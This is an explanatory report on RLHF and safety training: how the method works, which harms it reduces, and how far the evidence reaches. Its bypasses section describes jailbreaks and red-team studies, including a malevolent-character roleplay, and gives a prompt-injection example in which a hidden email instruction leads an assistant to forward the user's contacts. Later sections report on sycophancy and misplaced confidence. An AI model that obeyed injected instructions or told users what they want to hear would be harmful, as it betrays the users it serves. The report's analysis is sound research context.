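# RLHF as a general fix for language-model harms: what it prevents, how it is bypassed, and how far the evidence reaches

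## How RLHF works, and what counts as a harm and a bypass

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, where good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. The method became famous through chatbots, and OpenAI said it had used it to train ChatGPT when it released the chatbot in 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the main way developers adapted large language models before release.

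### From base model to chatbot

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a high probability to whichever token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave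 two sentences on Bush and his dates in office.

If half of all people believe a misconception, a base model that predicts human writing well will often repeat it, even if it can also produce the correct answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this case to explain the purpose of later training. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. The later training therefore selects among responses the base model can already produce.

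Suppose a user asks whether bleach and limescale remover clean better together. The web contains the correct warning that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, and probably also cleaning tips that recommend it. A base model could continue the question with the warning, one of those tips, or more questions about bathrooms.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard recipe for turning a base model into a usable assistant. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from its base model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors, or labellers.

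The labellers first wrote example replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with replies of this kind. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the examples are now instructions followed by good replies. For the bleach question, a labeller would write a sound answer, and training would make that answer more probable, token by token. This teaches the model what an answer looks like, but not which other answers are bad. Lambert counts that as one of the main differences from RLHF, which works on whole replies and uses data that include replies to avoid.

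Next, the model produced between four and nine replies to the same prompt and a labeller ranked them, which is often easier than writing a good reply from scratch. Ranking also yields a lot of data per prompt, since nine replies give 36 pairwise comparisons. For example, if the model produced both the chlorine warning and the go-ahead, the labeller might rank the warning higher. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings like this on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with a different last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and reply.

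In the last step, reinforcement learning, OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model generated a reply to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If the model generates the go-ahead at this stage, the go-ahead gets a low score and becomes rarer. No person reviews that reply, so human judgement affects this step only through the score.

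That score is noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. Ouyang and colleagues also state that the preferences were mostly those of their labellers and the researchers who instructed them, a much narrower set than "human values" suggests.

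### The formulas

The reward model rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. For two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the probability that a labeller picks $a$ over $b$, and $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the reward model's scores. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1 ($e$ is the constant 2.718...). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as $a$'s score rises further above $b$'s. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P$ over all the pairs, which makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If 88 labellers in 100 preferred the chlorine warning to the go-ahead, the two scores should end up about 2 apart, because $\sigma(2)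 = 0.88$. For example, the scores could be 1.5 for the warning and −0.5 for the go-ahead, since the formula depends only on the gap between them.

This gap reflects how consistently labellers choose one reply over the other, not how much damage the worse reply would do. The gap can be as large for a reply that nearly everyone finds clumsy as for one that could put someone in hospital.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model that does best on this objective:

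$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, and $r(x,y)$ is the same reward score as before, with the prompt now shown explicitly. The model in training is $\pi$, a rule that gives every possible reply a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and the replies that $\pi$ generates. $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning but before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each prompt is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over replies drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to replies that $\pi_{\text{start}}$ rarely produces. The developers set $\beta$, a positive number that determines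 how much reward the model must gain to offset a given amount of drift.

Training penalises drift from the starting model for two reasons. The first is that the reward model was trained only on replies of the kind the starting model produces, and Rafailov and colleagues note that its scores become unreliable for replies unlike those. The second is to keep replies varied. Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone unavoidably makes the model collapse into a degenerate distribution, which in the simplest case means giving the one top-scoring reply every time.

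With the penalty in place, the best possible model has an exact form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each reply's new probability is its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is $e$ raised to the power $r/\beta$, and divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all replies to the prompt $x$, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

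In a simplified version of the bleach question, the only possible replies are the warning and the go-ahead, which the starting model gives 40% and 60% of the time. Their scores differ by 2, and the optimum depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | Boost to the warning relative to the go-ahead, $\exp(2/\beta)$ | Warning | Go-ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
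| 0.1 | 485 million | almost 100% | about 3 in a billion |

At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that always gives the warning scores slightly below the optimum on the objective (1.04 against 1.06). Its average reward is higher (1.50 against 1.45), but its larger penalty outweighs the gain. The optimum therefore makes the go-ahead rare but never reduces its probability to zero, which is one reason people can get round trained refusals.

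Korbak and Perez interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops this interpretation and shows that maximising the objective amounts to moving the model as close as possible to $\pi^{*}$. In practice, trained models only approximate $\pi^{*}$, because nobody can sum $Z(x)$ over every possible reply and training uses a finite sample of prompts and replies.

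### Variants, and the loose use of the name

The optimum also gave rise to the best-known shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the labellers' pairs. This is possible because subtracting the rewards of two replies to the same prompt cancels the $Z(x)$ term, leaving a preference formula that contains only the probabilities of the two models. Each training step makes the labeller's preferred reply more probable relative to the other, and the steps are largest where the model has the pair in the wrong order. In the bleach example with $\beta = 0.5$, the warning has gone from 40% to 97.3% and the go-ahead from 60% to 2.7%, and putting those figures into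 the formula gives back the reward gap of 2. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes its appeal to this simplicity and to more stable training. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so it inherits the same properties, including the small probability that remains on the go-ahead.

Other variants change who judges the replies. In AI feedback, a language model compares them in place of the labellers, using a rubric that people wrote. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles, and the company has used it to train its Claude models. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same, but the preferences now depend on the wording of the principles and on how well the judging model applies them.

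Developers now combine these methods with one another and newer ones. Lambert divides post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, is right. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI documented in full in 2024, used about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) relied mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and added reward models for general preferences only at the end. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2026, developers using leading recipes trained many specialist models and merged them into one.

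Preference training is no longer central to post-training. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation between the same two researchers, Timbers says that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes and that classic RLHF has also gone out of fashion, although NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super still gained a lot from an RLHF stage. One of the specialist models used to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash covers safety, and the final model learns from it by imitating its output probabilities. This evidence comes from recipes that developers have published. Lambert thinks human comparisons probably still play some part, with synthetic data playing a bigger one, but he says this is a guess.

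People often say "RLHF" when they mean all of safety training, including supervised training on refusals, AI feedback and anything else a developer did after pre-training to stop harmful replies. The difference is small for a model from 2022 but can be large for a current one, where outsiders usually cannot tell which stage produced a given refusal. This report uses "RLHF" in the narrow sense where a study isolates the method, and "safety training" otherwise.

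### Accidental harm and misuse

The reward model predicts what labellers prefer, and nothing in the formulas refers to harm, so a harmful reply becomes rarer only if labellers mark it down. InstructGPT's labellers often had reason not to, because Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, even when a request was potentially harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness came first only in the final evaluation. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Two developers can therefore run much the same pipeline and get models that treat the same request in opposite ways.

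Labellers also have trouble recognising harm from text alone. Ouyang and colleagues first asked them whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the reply. Toxic text that does harm when a customer-service bot produces it might help a researcher train a toxicity detector. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group.

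The user's intent makes the biggest difference. Accidental harm is harm to the user or a third party that nobody in the conversation was trying to cause. The go-ahead on bleach is an example, because the user wants a clean bathroom, the developer wants the user unhurt, and the reply fails them both. Misuse is harm that the user intends and asks the model to help cause. A second user might ask which household products to combine to make a flatmate ill. The model should refuse this user, because the answer would supply the same fact that would have protected the first.

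Accidental harm and deliberate misuse require different evidence. People with innocent questions don't search for wording that makes a model fail, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts suggests that accidental harm is rare. That rate provides little evidence about deliberate misuse, because a user bent on misuse chooses wording to make the model fail, can try again after a refusal, and needs only one prompt that works.

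Some harms can occur with or without misuse. A model might disclose a private address in answer to a harmless question or because a stalker set out to extract it. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second is misuse.

### Bypasses and attacks

A bypass is any method of getting behaviour that safety training was supposed to prevent. Some bypasses change the model's weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can do if the developer has published them, making it an open-weight model. Others, called jailbreaks, use only the input. Casper and colleagues define jailbreaking as "subverting the constraints the system is normally meant to operate under". The second user jailbreaks the model if they get the poisoning advice by rewording the request. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if one wording works for most requests in a domain of harm, though studies differ on how much it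 has to cover.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one message contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, and the assistant follows it. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the outside material reach the model as one stream of text. Training a model to decline dangerous requests does not obviously help, because the hidden instruction may be for an ordinary office task, such as forwarding contacts, that the model would not normally refuse.

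Attacks also differ in whether they adapt to the target. In a static attack, a researcher sends the model a fixed list of known jailbreak prompts and counts the successes. In an adaptive attack, a person or program queries the model repeatedly and revises the input based on its replies. Developers can train their next model to refuse published prompts, and it will then do well on the static test even if slight variations of those prompts would still work. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts scored as producing the harmful behaviour) is therefore much stronger evidence that a model resists attack when the attacker was free to adapt.

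Finally, an attack may target the trained model, which is a set of weights, or a product built around it, such as a chatbot on a website. The developer may have added standing instructions to the product, along with classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring that leads to account suspensions. If the flatmate question gets a polite refusal, the model may have produced it, or a classifier may have blocked the request before the model generated a word, and the two can look the same to the user. A test through the public interface measures the whole product, while a test on downloaded weights measures the model alone, and whoever runs those weights can leave the filters out. A jailbreak of the bare model therefore may not work on the product, and a product that resists attack is weak evidence that the model's training is effective. Casper and colleagues recommend layers of this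 kind because they regard RLHF as an incomplete basis for safety and want other measures in place for when it fails.

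## How one training method came to be used against many harms

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced bigoted text in reply to prompts that did not ask for it. Given the words "Two Muslims walked into a", it continued with a shooting at a cartoon contest. In tests of analogies, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites this result as evidence that models reproduce the prejudices in their training text.

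In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it within days. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, attributes the withdrawal to the model's tendency to produce "biased nonsense". About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had been trained with RLHF, and did not have to withdraw it. Galactica had not been trained with RLHF, which probably explains much of the difference, although Meta had also promoted it as a tool for science, where made-up text does particular damage.

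### The harms on the table

The harms extend beyond slurs and stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sorted the risks of language models into six areas containing 21 risks, and marked each risk as observed or anticipated. *The AI risk repository*, which compared existing classifications of AI risk, used a later version of their scheme as its starting framework, partly because the work was among the most cited.

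The first two columns below follow the 2021 taxonomy. The third is a rough judgement of whether someone reading one reply could tell that something was wrong. This matters for RLHF because labellers work one prompt at a time.

| Area | Risks | Visible in a single reply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, exclusionary norms, toxic language, worse performance for some groups | Slurs, yes. Patterns across many replies, no |
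| Information hazards | Leaking private information, inferring it correctly, revealing other sensitive information | Sometimes. A labeller rarely knows whether an address is real |
| Misinformation | False statements, harm from bad medical or legal advice, nudges towards unethical or illegal acts | Only if the labeller knows the answer or checks it |
| Malicious uses | Cheap disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, surveillance and censorship | Often, unless the user disguises the purpose |
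| Human–computer interaction | Over-reliance on human-like systems, exploiting trust to get private information, stereotypes in the assistant's persona | Partly |
| Automation, access and environment | Energy use, inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative work, unequal access | No |

Weidinger and colleagues explain why the first row is split. Some stereotypes appear in a single output, but others appear only as a pattern across many outputs, as when a model that writes fantasy stories produces male villains but never female ones. No individual story is objectionable, so someone has to read many of them to find the bias.

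Weidinger and colleagues also traced the risks to different origins. Models leak private data because the data was in the training text, so developers can remove it beforehand or use differential privacy, a family of training techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one record. Models state falsehoods because their training rewards likely text, which is often untrue. Malicious use depends on who has access to the model. They warned against concluding that each harm needs its own remedy, since a fix applied later can be more practical than one at the source. RLHF is a later fix of this kind and leaves the training text unchanged.

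### One score for every harm

Many earlier remedies dealt with one harm or one mechanism at a time. Ouyang and colleagues list many of them. Some researchers removed training documents that resembled harmful phrases. Others blocked particular words during generation, adjusted the model's internal representations of words to reduce gender bias, or used a second, smaller model to steer the first away from toxic text. These methods generally required someone to specify the harm in advance, and they had side effects. Reducing toxicity, for example, could make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated those groups with toxic language.

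RLHF does not need a separate specification for each harm. Whether a labeller marks down a slur, a stranger's home address or unsafe advice about bleach, the choice helps train the same reward model. A developer who learns of a new harm can collect more comparisons without designing a new method.

Anthropic built its early research around a broad goal. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness alone meant avoiding offensive and discriminatory language, refusing to help with dangerous acts even when the request was disguised, and taking care with advice on sensitive matters. They chose the three words for being simple and memorable, and thought a very broad target would expose more failures than a narrow one.

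In the next step, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They reasoned that human feedback has the biggest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down.

Two results also gave some reason to hope that good behaviour would extend to requests nobody had listed. Askell and colleagues gave models a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, even though over 96% of their fine-tuning data was English. The likely explanation is that a large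 language model already represents many similarities between requests, so training on one changes its response to others. If labellers mark down help with robbing a bank, the model should also become less likely to help with robbing a jeweller's. Neither result shows how far refusals learned through RLHF extend to new requests, since Askell and colleagues used a prompt rather than RLHF and the InstructGPT result concerns following instructions.

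Putting everything into one score also creates a conflict, because a model can avoid harm by refusing every request but can please users by helping with anything. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Training on both kinds of data mostly solved this, particularly for larger models, but the result means that the effect of labels about one harm depends on the rest of the training data.

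### Popular, cheap and less toxic when asked

The early experiments gave developers a strong commercial reason to adopt RLHF. Labellers preferred replies from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

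Bai and colleagues addressed the further worry that safety would make models less capable. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, small models did worse on standard language tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Crowdworkers also preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect real tasks and that nobody was trying to provoke the model.

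The results on harm were more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. When they instructed the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. In the human ratings, the least toxic model was the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but labellers liked its replies least, and those replies may have been short or degenerate. InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions, which fits with its labellers having been told to put helpfulness first during training. Bai and colleagues trained on harmlessness directly, and their models were much harder to prompt into harmful replies than models trained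 for helpfulness alone.

RLHF did little to reduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a person in a given job, and checked whether the model found one more probable than the other. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on this measure. When it was instructed to be respectful, the gap in probability grew, so it scored as more biased. The test is crude because it counts a gap in either direction as bias, whether or not the more probable sentence is the stereotyped one. But Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF made their models more positive about every racial and religious group they tested without removing the bias between groups. One would expect both results if labellers see one reply at a time and the bias lies in the pattern across replies. Later studies have still found bias in models after safety training, along with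 sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3. On summarising and similar tasks, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also improved on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they describe the improvement as small though significant, and one version of the smallest model got slightly worse.

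Bai and colleagues expected that other techniques might be better than human feedback for training honesty. They told crowdworkers to reward honest replies but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with the wrong number of electors than to a reply in which the assistant admitted it did not know how the elections work.

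DeepMind tried to address some of these problems with Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022. Sparrow could search the web and show evidence for its factual claims, so people judging a reply could check them. DeepMind also replaced the general idea of harm with specific rules, such as not making threats, not giving hateful insults and not claiming to be a person. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and DeepMind used their judgements to train a second reward model alongside the one for general preference. Under these attacks Sparrow broke a rule 8% of the time, about a third of the rate of the prompted base model. It still showed biases across many replies, and DeepMind did not release it to the public. Sparrow's design partly abandoned the idea that labellers need no list of harms, since somebody had to write the rules, but it still turned every judgement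 into a reward for the same model.

### Resistance to attack

Most of these tests used fixed prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead studied red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They had 324 US crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's models and try to get offensive or harmful replies. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the reward model separately scored how harmful the replies were.

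The study covered models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. One had no safety measures, and another had a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. A third used rejection sampling: it generated 16 replies and showed the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, 7,871 of them on the RLHF models.

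The study attracted attention for finding that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. If that held, the method would work better on more capable models, the opposite of what many people feared. But the trend appears only in the reward model's scores, and the crowdworkers' own ratings show no clear relationship with size. As Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, RLHF trains a model to get good scores from that same reward model, so part of the improvement in those scores reflects what the model was trained to do. The crowdworkers' ratings are more independent but also noisy. When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement on how successful the attacks had been was only poor to fair. The study is therefore better evidence for the modest claim that RLHF lowers average harm than for the claim that RLHF models become harder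 to attack as they grow.

Many harmful replies remained even on the favourable measure. Rejection sampling did at least as well as RLHF at every model size, often by giving evasive answers. The prompt had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed questions, but it made no noticeable difference against people who could change their approach.

The attacks also reflected what crowdworkers thought to try. In a sample of 1,000, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and violence. Attempts to get advice on lying, cheating and similar conduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was less obvious. Some crowdworkers asked about bombs or illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that those people knew enough to judge the answers. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included plenty of Python. Anthropic's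 own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published data did not include this type of attack. The study therefore provides fairly little evidence about serious misuse, even though its results helped make RLHF look like a defence against misuse in general.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive topics such as medical advice and self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. In addition to ordinary RLHF, OpenAI had asked over 50 outside experts to probe the model and had used GPT-4 classifiers to judge replies against a written rubric during reinforcement learning. These classifiers rewarded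 the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from RLHF. OpenAI also reported that jailbreaks still worked.

### Who believed in a catch-all?

Narayanan and colleagues wrote that people had come to see RLHF as a "catch-all solution" to the harms of language models, but they did not name anyone who held that view. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) are more specific. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they write that companies and researchers often claim RLHF ensures that models conform to human values, and they warn against promoting it as a universal solution. Some of their clearest examples come from academic papers, including one that presents RLHF as crucial to ensuring that models match human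 intentions. The Anthropic passages they quote are more guarded. In one, Askell and colleagues concede that their criteria are partly subjective and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how far it meets them.

The developers' papers contain many similar caveats. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" and recommended them as one tool among several. They said developers should deploy language models only with great care, or not at all, for uses such as medical diagnosis, credit decisions and law enforcement. They also noted that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. Askell and colleagues said they had not achieved a helpful, honest and harmless model, and Ganguli and colleagues said their safety measures did not make a perfectly safe system.

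Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that applied human feedback to simulated robots and Atari games, and also an author of the InstructGPT paper. In a January 2023 essay, he defended his work on RLHF as a sensible first step but said that simple versions might be totally unworkable for more advanced AI. He warned that people may be unable to judge the consequences of a model's actions, and that a model might behave well in training and badly later. He also rejected treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

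Developers gave the broader view some encouragement. Anthropic defined alignment as being helpful, honest and harmless, and then published a method for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues headed one summary of their findings with the claim that alignment with human values had "essentially no cost to performance". A reader who saw the titles and abstracts but not the limitations could easily conclude that one method would cover most problems. But none of these papers claimed that RLHF was enough by itself, and several said it was not.

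Products show how much developers relied on RLHF better than papers do. With InstructGPT, OpenAI could restrict what customers built, monitor them and limit how much text they generated, and Ouyang and colleagues recommended such controls. ChatGPT was open to the public and accepted questions on any subject, so restricting it to approved uses made little sense. Trained refusals now had to cover medical questions and requests for racist jokes or weapons, all in the same conversation window. OpenAI also ran a separate moderation filter from the launch, so RLHF was not the only safeguard. But users saw the refusals, and journalists often treated each successful jailbreak as proof that the chatbot's safety had failed, which makes sense only if they expected the training to stop a determined user.

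Policy provides less support for the charge. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties for powerful models with dangerous capabilities. Its definition included these models even if developers had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting those capabilities, so it did not rest on the assumption that a model trained to refuse is safe.

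## Which harms RLHF reduces and which it leaves

RLHF makes harmful replies rarer when the raters comparing replies notice the harm and choose the alternative because of it. In ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, this explains much of the difference between the harms RLHF reduces and those it leaves. Raters notice slurs, but they often miss false statements, sometimes reward flattery, and cannot tell from one reply whether the model treats two groups of people differently.

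### Toxicity and covert bias

RLHF has a large measured effect on toxic output. Raters can spot a slur without outside knowledge, and most object to it, so the reward model gets a clear and consistent signal. OpenAI's figures imply that toxic output fell by nearly 90% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though other differences between the two models probably account for some of the drop.

Replies can also be prejudiced without containing anything offensive. Suppose two people ask for career advice, one writing in African American English and the other in Standard American English, and the model answers both politely but suggests less prestigious jobs to the first. The bias shows only when someone compares the two replies, which the usual labelling task doesn't do because it compares replies to the same prompt. Researchers call this covert bias, in contrast to overt bias, which appears when the text names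 a racial group.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference training changes covert bias. They used a method that Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had adapted from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear the same passage in two accents and judge the speakers. The model reads a tweet in African American English, or its translation into Standard American English, inside a frame such as "He says '...'. He is", and the researchers record the probability it gives to various adjectives as the next word. The score for a trait $t$ is

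$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th tweet, $y_i$ is its translation and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the tweet and 1% after the translation, that pair contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. A model that ignored dialect would score 0 on every trait.

Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert biases in models trained with RLHF, but they compared finished models that differed in many other ways. Barnhart and colleagues trained a model themselves, using Meta's base model Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried DPO and ORPO, two similar methods that need no reward model, and RLOO, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. None of the three changed the covert pattern much. Both before and after training, Llama 3 associated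 very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. The broad pattern also persisted after DPO training that ran three times as long, training on two other preference datasets, and training on about 75,000 examples translated into African American English, and in some cases the bias grew.

Overt bias was easier to change, although the traits the models most associated with African Americans when the group was named were still unfavourable on average. The average shift in covert trait scores fell from 0.175 to 0.053 when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, as it usually does in practice.

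These experiments adjusted a small set of added weights, using preference data that had little to do with dialect. They therefore show that general harmlessness data does not remove covert bias, but they do not test whether data aimed at that bias would. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained much more extensively, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues count this as a new bias, though the harm from such a uniform shift is not obvious. Nearly every model also associated less prestigious jobs with African American English when the two sets of tweets differed in meaning, so the tweets' subject matter may explain part of that result.

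A developer who tests only for overt bias could easily be misled. Barnhart and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 Vision without training it further. The model associated extreme traits with African American English in text, but with white people when shown photographs.

### False statements

Raters can mark down a false statement only if they know it is false or check it. This probably explains why InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the raters had the source text. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

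Raters who cannot check an answer's facts judge it by what they can see. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF by Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), cites experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. RLHF can also reward a confident tone. If the starting model tends to sound confident when it is right, raters who pick correct answers will mostly pick confident ones, and the reward model may learn to score confidence highly.

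*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a general version of this problem. Suppose half of a model's replies are helpful and mention AI a lot, while the other half are poor and do not. Raters choose the helpful replies, but their labels do not record why, so the reward model can end up rewarding any mention of AI. Reinforcement learning then makes the model mention AI more often.

Comparisons do not record how serious an error is, so a majority can also outvote the raters who notice a dangerous one. Suppose a medical answer gets a dose dangerously wrong. If 40% of raters notice and reject it, and the other 60% prefer it because it is clearer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, above the safe answer. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer by $\exp(\log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A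 starting model that gave the two answers equally often would then give the dangerous one 98% of the time.

Open models become more confident after post-training, often with little change in accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to final releases, on multiple-choice questions. Post-training changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four tests, and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. But it made the models' preference for their own answer over the runner-up roughly two to twenty times larger. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above the share they got right. The comparison covers all of post-training, not safety training alone. OpenAI also reported that post-training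 harmed GPT-4's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

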